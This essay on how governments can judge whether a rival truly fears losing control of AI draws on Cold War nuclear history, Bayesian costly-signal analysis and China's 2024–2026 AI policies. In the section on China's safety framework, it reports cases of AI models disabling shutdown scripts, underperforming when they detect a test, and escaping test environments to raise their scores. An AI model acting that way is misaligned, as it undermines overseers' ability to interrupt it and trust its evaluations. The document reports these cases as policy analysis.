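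The director of Kennedy's arms control agency recalled that Kennedy used to think out loud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. Atomic Energy Commission chairman Glenn Seaborg's diary entry for 21 June 1963 describes a White House meeting about the test ban. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a passage that the State Department left out of its published history, about an "accidental drop" on those facilities.

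That July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or let the Americans do so. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without one "shouted the loudest".

Washington next considered acting with Taiwan. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid when he visited in September. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. The plan needed so many sorties that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

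Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did the most to change the argument. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. He expected China's leaders to be careful because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to it. According to the National Security Archive, in his October study he saw the bomb's "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. In April 1964 he studied a strike on China's nuclear sites and found that it would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. The strike might miss sites that the Americans didn't know about. China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and would probably rebuild underground.

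In terms of the sabotage rule set out earlier, Johnson lowered his government's estimate of the harm a strike could prevent and raised its estimate of the drawbacks. Bundy thought a summary of this work understated the political consequences. But on 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that letting China test a bomb was better than attacking it alone and without provocation. They were still open to joint action, and ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either superpower.

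A strike might well have failed anyway. American analysts wrongly thought that China would use plutonium and that Baotou had a reactor to make it. The uranium plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson believed might never be finished, had already produced weapons-grade material in January 1964, and a raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant.

US agencies also misjudged when China would first test a bomb. According to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), the US Air Force thought in February 1961 that China might test one that year. In August 1964 the CIA thought that a test would not come until after the end of the year, but China tested a bomb that October. Arnold fears similar errors about AI.

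It is hard to say how much Mao's own words contributed to this. The columnist Stewart Alsop called for force in an article titled "The Madness of Mao Tse-tung", and officials regarded Beijing as the more dangerous communist capital. But their main worries were that a nuclear China would weaken American influence in Asia and that India or Japan might want bombs too. They would have had the same worries if Mao had spoken of nuclear war with horror. In the terms used for AI, officials in Washington feared domination more than a reckless accident.

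US officials continued to discuss attacks on China for a while after the test. President Johnson's *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964) assured Americans that the test's military significance "should not be overestimated". Yet within weeks his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested hitting China's nuclear sites if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. In 1965, navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. Johnson did not want war with China and approved neither proposal.

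### Moscow withdraws its help, then threatens

The Soviet Union had promised China a sample atomic bomb in October 1957, a month before Mao's speech. The Soviets began to back out of the agreement in June 1959, and they never delivered the bomb or the key parts of a promised plutonium plant. They told Beijing that they did not want to endanger test-ban talks with the West. They were also angry that Mao had started the 1958 crisis without consulting them. His remarks about half of humanity may have added to their distrust, but they kept helping China for 19 months after the speech.

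In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and fighting spread along the border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Americans had asked the Soviets much the same question six years earlier. Washington did not offer support, though Burr and Richelson mention a claim that President Richard Nixon seriously considered giving tacit support. They leave open whether Moscow intended to attack.

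China's leaders took the threat seriously. Zhou met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport on 11 September, and China agreed to border talks. The leaders then began to worry that the talks were a cover for a surprise attack. In mid-October, shortly before the Soviet negotiators arrived, most of the Chinese leaders left the capital. Mao went to Wuhan and his defence minister, Lin Biao, went to Suzhou, while Zhou stayed behind to run the government. Lin put the armed forces on high alert. The talks opened on 20 October and no attack came.

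This evacuation is the best evidence that Mao feared a nuclear strike. It disrupted the government, and he kept it secret, so he wasn't doing it to impress anyone. It doesn't prove that his earlier statements were lies, because he could have believed that China would survive a nuclear war and still not wanted to be in the capital when one started. The Soviet threats also didn't make China give up its weapons. It carried out two nuclear tests in late September, while the danger seemed high.

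### Bluff, belief or morale?

Many observers thought Mao was bluffing from weakness. A country without nuclear weapons can't threaten to retaliate in kind, but it can try to convince an enemy that bombing would not make it surrender. Mao's talk of blackmail in 1955 fits this explanation well, as does Khrushchev's remark about shouting. The specialists UPI consulted in 1964 thought Mao knew how dangerous the bomb was but expected fear of retaliation to stop anyone from using it.

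Mao also sounds somewhat calculating in the Nehru minutes. He said that Nehru was better placed to advise President Eisenhower against war, because Eisenhower would take the same advice from China as an attempt to frighten him with revolution. Mao evidently understood how his argument would sound in Washington. But if he was only bluffing the Americans, it is odd that he made his most shocking remark to a meeting of allies and then softened it. He may instead have wanted the Soviets to be bolder with the West now that they were ahead in rockets.

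One reason to think Mao meant what he said is that he told very different listeners much the same thing over several years, and defended it when Nehru challenged him. The view also followed from his theory that world wars produce revolutions, which the first two world wars seemed to confirm. The belief that China would survive was not absurd in 1954. Even Nehru allowed that China and India might suffer less than industrial countries, whose nerve centres were easier to destroy.

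Mao's belief that China would survive a nuclear war did not mean he was willing to start one. He asked for years of peace in his talk with Nehru and in both versions of the Moscow speech. He and Nehru largely agreed on how many people would die, and differed mainly over how bad the catastrophe would be. Nehru thought that such a war might end organized government, while Mao thought that people would rebuild and that the new world would be better.

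Mao also wanted to keep up morale at home and in other communist parties. The edited Moscow speech includes his rule for dealing with enemies, which was to despise them strategically but take them seriously tactically. In November 1958, soon after the second crisis over the islands, Peking Review (1958) printed a collection of his sayings on paper tigers. If the paper tiger slogan was meant to keep up morale, it was compatible with China building its own bomb.

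Mao seems to have called the atom bomb a paper tiger to keep up morale, but he also seems to have believed his argument about survivors. He talked this way to foreigners as a bluff when the United States was threatening him. He could have said all this without being indifferent to nuclear war, and his conduct is strong evidence that he wasn't. Burr and Richelson conclude that, for all Mao's "cavalier rhetoric", the officials who predicted that a nuclear China would be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy. But this is only one outcome, and a reckless gamble can also turn out well, as the ambush on Zhenbao could have ended much worse.

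### Mao as a guide to an unworried AI power

The events of 1969 support the idea that threats can restrain a government that doesn't seem to share its rival's fear. Mao could speak lightly about half of humanity dying in the abstract, but he reacted quickly when the Soviet Union seemed about to attack. The Soviet threats won only a small concession, border talks. This fits the earlier argument that a worried AI power has a better chance of changing how its rival builds superintelligence than of making it stop. American nuclear threats in the 1950s had backfired by helping persuade Mao to start his nuclear programme.

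The case also suggests that playing down a catastrophe may backfire on a leader. Mao may have made China harder to intimidate, but he also gave foreigners a reason to stop it from getting the bomb. An AI power that scoffs at loss of control to improve its bargaining position would run the same risk.

The comparison is weak in another respect, because nobody has seen a demonstration of losing control of AI comparable to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 1946 people around the world knew what atomic bombs had done to those cities, so Mao could argue about what such weapons meant for politics but not about whether they worked.

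Mao also had no nuclear weapons when he made these remarks, so he could have provoked a nuclear war but couldn't have launched the first nuclear strike. A government that dismissed the risk of losing control while building superintelligence would be creating the danger itself.

Finally, a nuclear war starts when somebody decides to use a weapon, or believes that an enemy has. Mao could therefore be wrong about how humanity would fare after a nuclear war and still keep China safe by being careful with its enemies. A government that was wrong about AI could avoid every confrontation with its rival and still lose control of a system in its own laboratory. The rival would have to watch how that government ran its laboratories as well as how it behaved abroad.

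## How can a government tell whether its rival really fears losing control of AI?

Mao's remarks about nuclear war were a poor guide to his conduct, and what leaders say about AI could mislead in the same way. A government may exaggerate its fear of losing control to slow a rival down, or hide a real fear to look strong or get better terms in negotiations. Better evidence comes from actions a government would be unlikely to take unless it were afraid, which political scientists call costly signals. Even so, judging a rival's beliefs is hard. American analysts spent years arguing over whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, and when Soviet officials later discussed it, neither camp proved entirely right.

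### What a speech is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much an observer should learn from a speech or an act. Let $F$ mean that the rival's leaders really fear losing control, and let $E$ be the evidence. Then

$$P(F\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E\mid F)\,P(F)+P(E\mid \neg F)\,(1-P(F))}$$

$P(F)$ is the probability the observer assigned to the fear being real before seeing the evidence. $P(E\mid F)$ is the chance of seeing the evidence if the fear is real, and $P(E\mid \neg F)$ is the chance of seeing it if the fear isn't real.

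Suppose an observer is 30% sure that a rival's fear is real, and the rival's leader then gives a speech about runaway AI. Sincere leaders would give that speech 90% of the time. Insincere ones would give it 60% of the time, because it costs them little and might slow the other side down. The observer's belief should rise to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.6\times0.7}\approx 39\%$$

Now suppose the rival halts one of its own training runs, which sincere leaders would do only 30% of the time and insincere ones only 3%. The observer's belief that the rival is sincere should rise from 30% to 81%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the size of the change depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 for the speech and 10 for the halt.

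| What the observer sees | Chance if the fear is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| No speech | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| A halted training run | 30% | 3% | 81% |
| No halt | 70% | 97% | 24% |

Silence is more informative than the speech only because the example assumes that worried leaders seldom hide their fear. If they hid it often enough to give the speech only 60% of the time, the observer would learn nothing from whether a leader gave it. A government's decision not to halt reveals little about whether it is worried, because most worried governments would carry on too.

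Repeating the speech doesn't help much. Five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the speech would raise the observer's belief to 76%, but speeches by five ministers are not independent, because a government that has decided to feign fear can have all five say the same thing.

The 3% chance that an unworried government would halt has to cover every reason for stopping other than fear of losing control, such as a chip shortage, a technical failure or a show for foreigners. If those reasons together made a halt 15% likely, seeing one would raise the observer's belief that the rival fears losing control to only 46%.

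The more a state fears losing control, the less sure it needs to be that its rival is sincere before it pauses. If sincere rivals always paused and insincere ones never did, a mildly worried state with a $C$ of 2 would need to be 79% sure, the threshold calculated earlier. The halt would raise its belief just above that level, but the speech would not. A state with a $C$ of 5 would pause on its initial 30% belief that the rival is sincere.

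### Why the kind of cost matters

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply research on costly signals to AI. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That is a different belief from fear of losing control, but many of the same difficulties arise. They distinguish four kinds of cost, using a classification by the political scientist Quek:

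- A government that ties its hands pays only if it breaks its word, for example by losing its reputation after a public promise.
- It pays a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later.
- It pays an instalment cost later, whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.
- It pays a reducible cost up front but can recover some of it by behaving as promised. For example, it could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the commitment.

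Patell and Guest think that sunk and instalment costs would do little to reassure anyone. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would accept these costs just as readily and wait for its chance. Tying hands is also weak, because voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be unable to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, but governments have little experience using them this way.

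A government that wanted to fake a fear of losing control could also pay a fixed sum. Halting its own AI project is harder to fake because the loss depends on what the government believes. In the extended race model, a state with a $C$ of 1 lowers its payoff by 0.22 if it pauses while an equal rival races. A state with a $C$ of 5 loses 0.10, and one with a $C$ of 10 gains 0.03. A long halt is therefore good evidence of extreme fear, but it is a poor test for moderate fear because a moderately worried state would also rather race.

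A short halt proves less, because an unworried state might stage one to trick its rival into pausing and then race.

Patell and Guest also describe two problems that would affect even an honest signal. First, a state's incentives may change as it becomes more powerful, so a government that halts a minor training run might not halt one it expects to bring victory. Second, leaders are replaced or change their minds, so evidence of one president's fear may reveal little about the next president's views. Partly for this reason, Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy. Private assurances are easy to give insincerely, but regular contact gives each side a chance to notice when the other's aims have shifted.

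### Six indicators

A halted training run would be rare, so an observer would usually have to rely on other evidence. The following table ranks six indicators by roughly how much a government gives up to provide them, from most to least.

| Indicator | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting inspection | Secrets, and the chance to cheat unnoticed | Inspectors may see only the sites that the government declares |
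| Limits on state-backed projects | Capabilities that might have won the race | The project may have been failing, or the work may continue elsewhere |
| Binding domestic rules | Speed and profits for the country's own companies | The rules may serve censorship or consumer protection, and exempt the military |
| Disclosing incidents at its own expense | Reputation, and details of its weaknesses | The news may have been about to leak, or may suit a government that wants to blame a company |
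| Safety spending | Money and researchers' time | More reliable AI also sells better, and officials can relabel existing budgets |
| Internal speeches and party texts | Very little | Officials may repeat a line for the sake of ideology or morale |

The order depends on the details. A country would give up more by passing a strict law that closed its best laboratory than by letting inspectors tour an unimportant one.

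Inspection also works less well for AI than for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is harmless. Patell and Guest add that inspectors would have to establish both that the known systems lacked dangerous capabilities and that no secret systems existed. A government can also accept inspection without fearing loss of control. If it is behind, it may welcome mutual inspection because it has more to learn from the leader's laboratories than the leader has to learn from the laggard's.

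It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was made by a company or its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. An observer who thinks this way could take a company's voluntary delay as a sign that its government fears losing control of AI, or take a company's recklessness as a sign that its government is unconcerned, and be wrong in either case.

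Internal texts require the least sacrifice from a government, but they may still reveal more than public speeches because they are not meant to influence the rival. An observer can also combine several weaker indicators. For example, a worried government might be three times as likely as an unworried one to pass a certain law, and also three times as likely to disclose a certain accident. If the two indicators are independent, seeing both would raise the estimated probability that the government is worried from 30% to 79%, almost as much as the halted run would.

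### Did Soviet leaders think they could win a nuclear war?

The American debate in the 1970s about Soviet beliefs is probably the best historical test of such methods. Analysts had military data, published doctrine and leaders' speeches, and researchers could later ask Soviet officials what they had really thought.

In 1976, the director of central intelligence, George Bush, had a group of outside experts challenge the official estimates of Soviet nuclear strategy. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the group, known as Team B. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), gave the group's views rather than the agency's. The report acknowledged that the organizers had picked members known for taking a more sombre view of the Soviet threat, and that the group had at most twelve weeks.

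Team B accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders would behave as Americans would in their place. Americans generally thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Moscow did too. Team B also thought the analysts relied too heavily on "hard" data from technical sources and neglected "soft" data about Soviet strategic ideas. It concluded that Soviet leaders seemed to have decided that nuclear war "could be fought and won". It pointed to the scale of their weapons programmes, and it gave more weight to civil defence and protected command posts than the official estimates had.

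Team B attributed Soviet caution to a realistic view of the balance of power, and expected that caution to fade as the balance shifted in the Soviet Union's favor. On this theory, Soviet leaders would act cautiously for the time being whether or not they feared nuclear war. An observer who accepted the theory could not treat their caution as evidence of fear.

Pipes made the argument publicly in July 1977 in a *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear ...". That October, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported a talk in which he predicted that the Soviets would lead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes Pipes's view that the Soviets believed the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a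 viable society".

Soviet leaders said otherwise. According to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev several times called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", and in 1982 he promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Sceptics could dismiss such statements as propaganda. A Hoover Institution commentary says that Moscow had worked hard since the late 1960s to convince Americans that it shared their strategic ideas, while the Soviet military wrote down its real thinking in dry and mostly classified journals.

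Most American specialists held a view in between. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) reports that almost all of them thought Moscow did not want a nuclear war but planned to fight and hoped to prevail if one came. Fritz Ermarth, who worked for the CIA, argued in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* that the Soviets saw preparing to survive and win a war as a way to prevent one. The official estimate of December 1976 also said Soviet doctrine considered nuclear war winnable. Military intelligence agencies went further, while the State Department's analysts refused to describe Soviet aims as "war-winning".

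In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Intelligence Committee accepted some of Team B's criticisms, especially on technical questions. But the committee found that the team represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its time attacking old estimates.

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

In 1995, John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull finished a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officers, military analysts and arms industry officials. Hines also used these interviews in the doctoral thesis already mentioned.

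The officials described leaders who were frightened of nuclear war. In June 1968, the head of the main missile research institute showed a Defence Ministry council that the Soviet Union would lose a nuclear war even if it struck first. In 1972, Brezhnev took part in an exercise that simulated an American attack. In the simulation, the attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industrial capacity. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, recalled that Brezhnev turned pale and trembled when asked to press a button that would authorize retaliation. Brezhnev repeatedly asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" Danilevich said that the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise up to 1990.

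Official texts showed very little of this fear. Danilevich said officials never circulated the 1972 results and that later models understated the destruction to maintain morale, for example by assuming that some American warheads would miss or fail to explode. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, said that for ideological reasons the state had to keep up an official belief in victory. The doctrine Team B described did exist, but Team B was wrong to treat it as a guide to what the leaders believed.

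The shelters were also ambiguous evidence. Team B had seen civil defence as part of a plan to win a nuclear war. Hines thinks the shelters show more pessimism than eagerness, because they suggest that leaders expected to endure an attack and hoped to save themselves. But Tsygichko thought the heavy spending on survival showed that the leadership would enter a nuclear war in some circumstances. Danilevich admitted that, until the early 1980s, officials accepted that survival was possible.

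Team B did better on other questions.

| Question | Team B | What the interviews suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Did Soviet leaders privately expect to win a nuclear war? | Yes | No, although some officials thought that part of the country might survive |
| Did they prepare seriously to fight one? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they regard mutual vulnerability as desirable? | No | No |
| Might they strike first if an American attack seemed imminent? | Yes | Yes in the 1960s, and the military apparently never fully gave up the option |
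| Did the arms build-up show aggressive aims? | Yes | Not reliably, because the arms industry drove much of it |

A member of Team B later told WGBH, a public broadcaster, that a panel appointed by President Carter's national security adviser had reached conclusions similar to Team B's within a couple of years. But the conclusion described in the interview was that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Almost everyone agreed on that, and it doesn't show that Soviet leaders expected to win.

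Some of Team B's opponents were too relaxed. Burr and Savranskaya report that American officials came to play down the chance of a pre-emptive Soviet strike, which, according to the study, could have been disastrous in a crisis. The Soviets considered striking first partly because they were afraid. Their early missiles took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to arm, so they doubted that they could retaliate after an attack. Generals who remembered the German invasion of 1941 were determined not to be surprised again. Likewise, a rival that fears losing control of AI may be more likely to sabotage someone else's project, so good evidence of its fear does not show that it will be passive.

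Soviet analysts also engaged in mirror-imaging. Their tests in the 1960s showed that a nuclear explosion at ground level could disable missiles in silos up to a kilometre away. They assumed that American scientists had learned the same thing, so when satellite photographs showed American silos close together and poorly protected, they decided that the missiles were meant for a first strike. But the Americans planned around explosions in the air and used a different standard for counting a silo as destroyed. The Soviets misread accurate photographs because they were wrong about what Americans believed. A government that finds the danger of runaway AI obvious could make a similar mistake by assuming that any well-informed rival must see it too. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) contends that Team B's warnings about such errors still apply to American assessments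 of adversaries.

The interviews have limits as evidence. The officials were recalling events from decades earlier and had reasons to make themselves look sensible, and several of the best stories come from Danilevich alone. Andrew Marshall, who commissioned the study at the Pentagon, was not fully persuaded by its account of the arms industry. But the officials also admitted to things that made them look bad, including falsified models and plans for pre-emption.

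### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Good evidence is useful only if someone pays attention to it. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), studied how American and British governments judged their adversaries' intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 documents on three cases: Carter and the Soviet Union, Reagan and Gorbachev, and Britain and Nazi Germany. She tested whether observers relied on an adversary's military capabilities, its costly actions, or whatever their own beliefs and jobs led them to notice. The third explanation fitted best. She did not assess whether the observers were right.

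Leaders relied on their prior beliefs and on vivid personal impressions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Carter decided that Moscow was expansionist, partly because he felt betrayed by Brezhnev, whom he had met that June. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an aberration. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev over four summits. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in 1938 and thought that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word.

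Intelligence services focused on military capabilities, which they were used to counting. American agencies revised their view of Soviet aims only in mid-1989, about a year after Reagan revised his. By then Gorbachev had accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles, begun withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections.

Similar habits would make it harder to judge a rival's fear of AI. Intelligence agencies would probably count chips and data centres, but they couldn't use those counts to tell a moderately worried state from an unworried one if both are racing. Leaders would probably rely on their impressions from summits, where a speech about human control is easy to give and a skilled politician can make it sound heartfelt.

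Bayes' rule also helps explain why officials can see the same act and still disagree. After seeing a rival halt a training run, an official who had put the chance that its fear was real at 5% would raise that to 34%, while a colleague who had started at 60% would end at 94%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Some people won't change their minds at all. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, admitted that Gorbachev had given Washington exactly the missile treaty it wanted, but insisted that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had abandoned its aggressive designs.

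A government can decide in advance what would count as evidence that its rival fears losing control of AI. From 1987, Reagan publicly named actions that he wanted Gorbachev to take, such as leaving Afghanistan and releasing dissidents, and took it seriously when Gorbachev responded. A government could likewise name a particular limit or inspection that would persuade it. Its own sceptics would then find it harder to dismiss the rival's agreement. But the rival would also know what to fake, so the government would have to ask for something that an unworried rival would hate to give up.

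## How seriously do China's leaders take the risk?

China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough to plan for it, but they have given up little to prevent it. Every year since 2024, Chinese regulators have published an account of how AI might escape human control, and in 2026 Xi Jinping said repeatedly that it must not. Most of this is speeches or voluntary guidance, which a government could produce without being afraid. The same officials put AI development first and support companies that give their models away. The leadership seems to see loss of control as a real problem that good engineering and supervision can manage, and to worry more about political stability and American technology.

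### What Xi has said

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked authorities to pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks" and said AI should always remain under human control, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. He stressed human control again on his visit to the United States in September. On 19 November he told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to the official account in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

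Xi's speeches don't bind companies, but Chinese officials build policy around his instructions and quote them at length, so a line he repeats for months probably affects what ministries work on. The July wording also suggests that his speechwriters had read the technical material. "Intrinsic" and "derivative" are categories Chinese regulators use for AI risks, and they count AI breaking away from human control as derivative.

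Xi had diplomatic reasons to say all this, and he might well have given the same speeches even if he were not worried. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) notes that in the same July speech Xi objected to governments stretching the idea of national security, a complaint about American technology controls. That week, governments also signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Talk of human control helps China present itself as the responsible power while Washington opposes global rules.

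### The spy chief's six dangers

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for China's intelligence services and secret police. On 13 September 2026 he published a long article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, lists the six risks he described:

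1. Hostile forces using AI to spread rumours and threaten "political security, institutional security, and ideological security".
2. AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
3. Espionage and data leaks.
4. Foreign technology controls and monopolies.
5. The use of algorithms in governing society.
6. AI's effect on warfare.

None of these is AI escaping human control. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, although he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. He was worried about what foreigners could do with AI that worked as they intended, which is closer to a fear of domination than of losing control.

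His proposed remedies fit the same concern. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, faster legislation, and more research on chips and basic software. He didn't ask anyone to slow down. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

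Chen's article is better evidence than a summit speech in one respect, because he wrote it mainly for Chinese officials. But one would expect a security minister to put subversion and spying first. Liu reports in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* that Chen called online rumours the most common hazard in an earlier article for the same journal. His silence about runaway AI shows what his ministry works on, but it is much weaker evidence of what Xi believes.

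### Three versions of a framework

The most detailed official Chinese texts on loss of control come from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration. It has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024.

The 2024 version contained China's first explicit scenario of losing control. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources by itself, replicated itself, developed self-awareness and sought power, and so competed with humans for control. The scenario was one extreme possibility in a long list of risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 version as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

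In 2025, the drafters added that such a system might emerge from a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, as quoted in China Daily. They also made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the countermeasures. Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and operators should have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, wrote in an official commentary that the revision had brought existential risks into policy.

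The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September, the day after Chen's article. It goes beyond the earlier versions by describing things that AI systems have already done. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It doesn't name the models. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

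More striking still, the preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about roughly the same recursion, but the preface calls only for "attention and vigilance," and the general principles call only for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

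Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 aimed the 2025 version mainly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, even though it publishes these texts in English as well as Chinese and ties them to Xi's diplomatic initiative on AI governance. TC260 released that version at a domestic cybersecurity event. At the United Nations a week later, China promoted a different and vaguer initiative about spreading AI through the economy. The first version had also led to Chinese technical standards, which suggests it was more than propaganda.

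A text written for a government's own engineers is harder to dismiss than a speech, but it still takes little effort to publish. If a worried government would be twice as likely as an unworried one to publish the frameworks, an observer who was 30% sure that China's leaders were worried should become 46% sure after seeing them. The factor of two is only a guess, and it covers all three versions together because the same committee wrote them.

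### What the rules require

The frameworks are voluntary, but companies have a reason to follow the latest one. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against.

Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, come closer to being binding. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines that tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. A developer could satisfy much of this with features that customers want anyway, such as safeguards against an agent deleting their files.

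In July, the national standards authority approved work on a compulsory standard for the security of AI agents. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry newsletter from China's 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, calls it the first in the world. The state planning agency also promised to speed up work on a general AI law. Neither was in force when the newsletter reported them, and their significance will depend on what they contain.

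| Text or rule | On losing control | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches, July to November 2026 | AI must always remain under human control | Nothing directly, though officials are expected to follow his line |
| Chen's article, September 2026 | Not among his six risks | Nothing |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Self-replication and power-seeking, and later deception and resistance to shutdown | Nothing, but regulators can use them as a yardstick |
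| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Developers should be able to detect, stop and reverse improper behaviour |
| Compulsory agent standard | Not yet known | Companies would have to comply once it took effect |
| Existing reviews before launch | Not their main purpose | Public AI services must pass a security review and register |

The last row lists the strongest rule in force, and it shows that Beijing can restrict AI companies when it wants to. But Sheehan and Singer find that the main reason for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. The reviews cover services offered to the public, which would not include a dangerous model that a laboratory used only to help build the next one.

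These measures require considerably less sacrifice than the stronger signals of fear described earlier. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, although its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors. None of these measures limits how capable a model may become or commits the state to pausing its own projects.

### Development first

The latest framework calls for equal weight on development and safety, but then makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Under it, regulators should also tolerate mistakes and try out new technologies in "sandboxes", where they can supervise experiments under looser rules. A government that thought the next large training run might be uncontrollable would probably not write its safety policy this way.

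China's main AI policy since August 2025 has been "AI Plus", a plan to spread the technology through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. In November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer said that AI would remain a priority in the five-year plan for 2026–30 (Li 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January 2026 that countries were running a marathon with a blurred finish line. According to Global Times, he said the winner would be whoever spread AI through the economy most efficiently, and that technical breakthroughs would not decide it.

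This supports a narrower conclusion than the common one that China doesn't care about the danger, because putting AI into factories and hospitals is a different project from building a superintelligence. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain the most power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely, whoever invents it. A government that agreed with Ding could pursue AI hard without racing towards recursive self-improvement. It might be unworried simply because it doesn't expect superintelligence soon.

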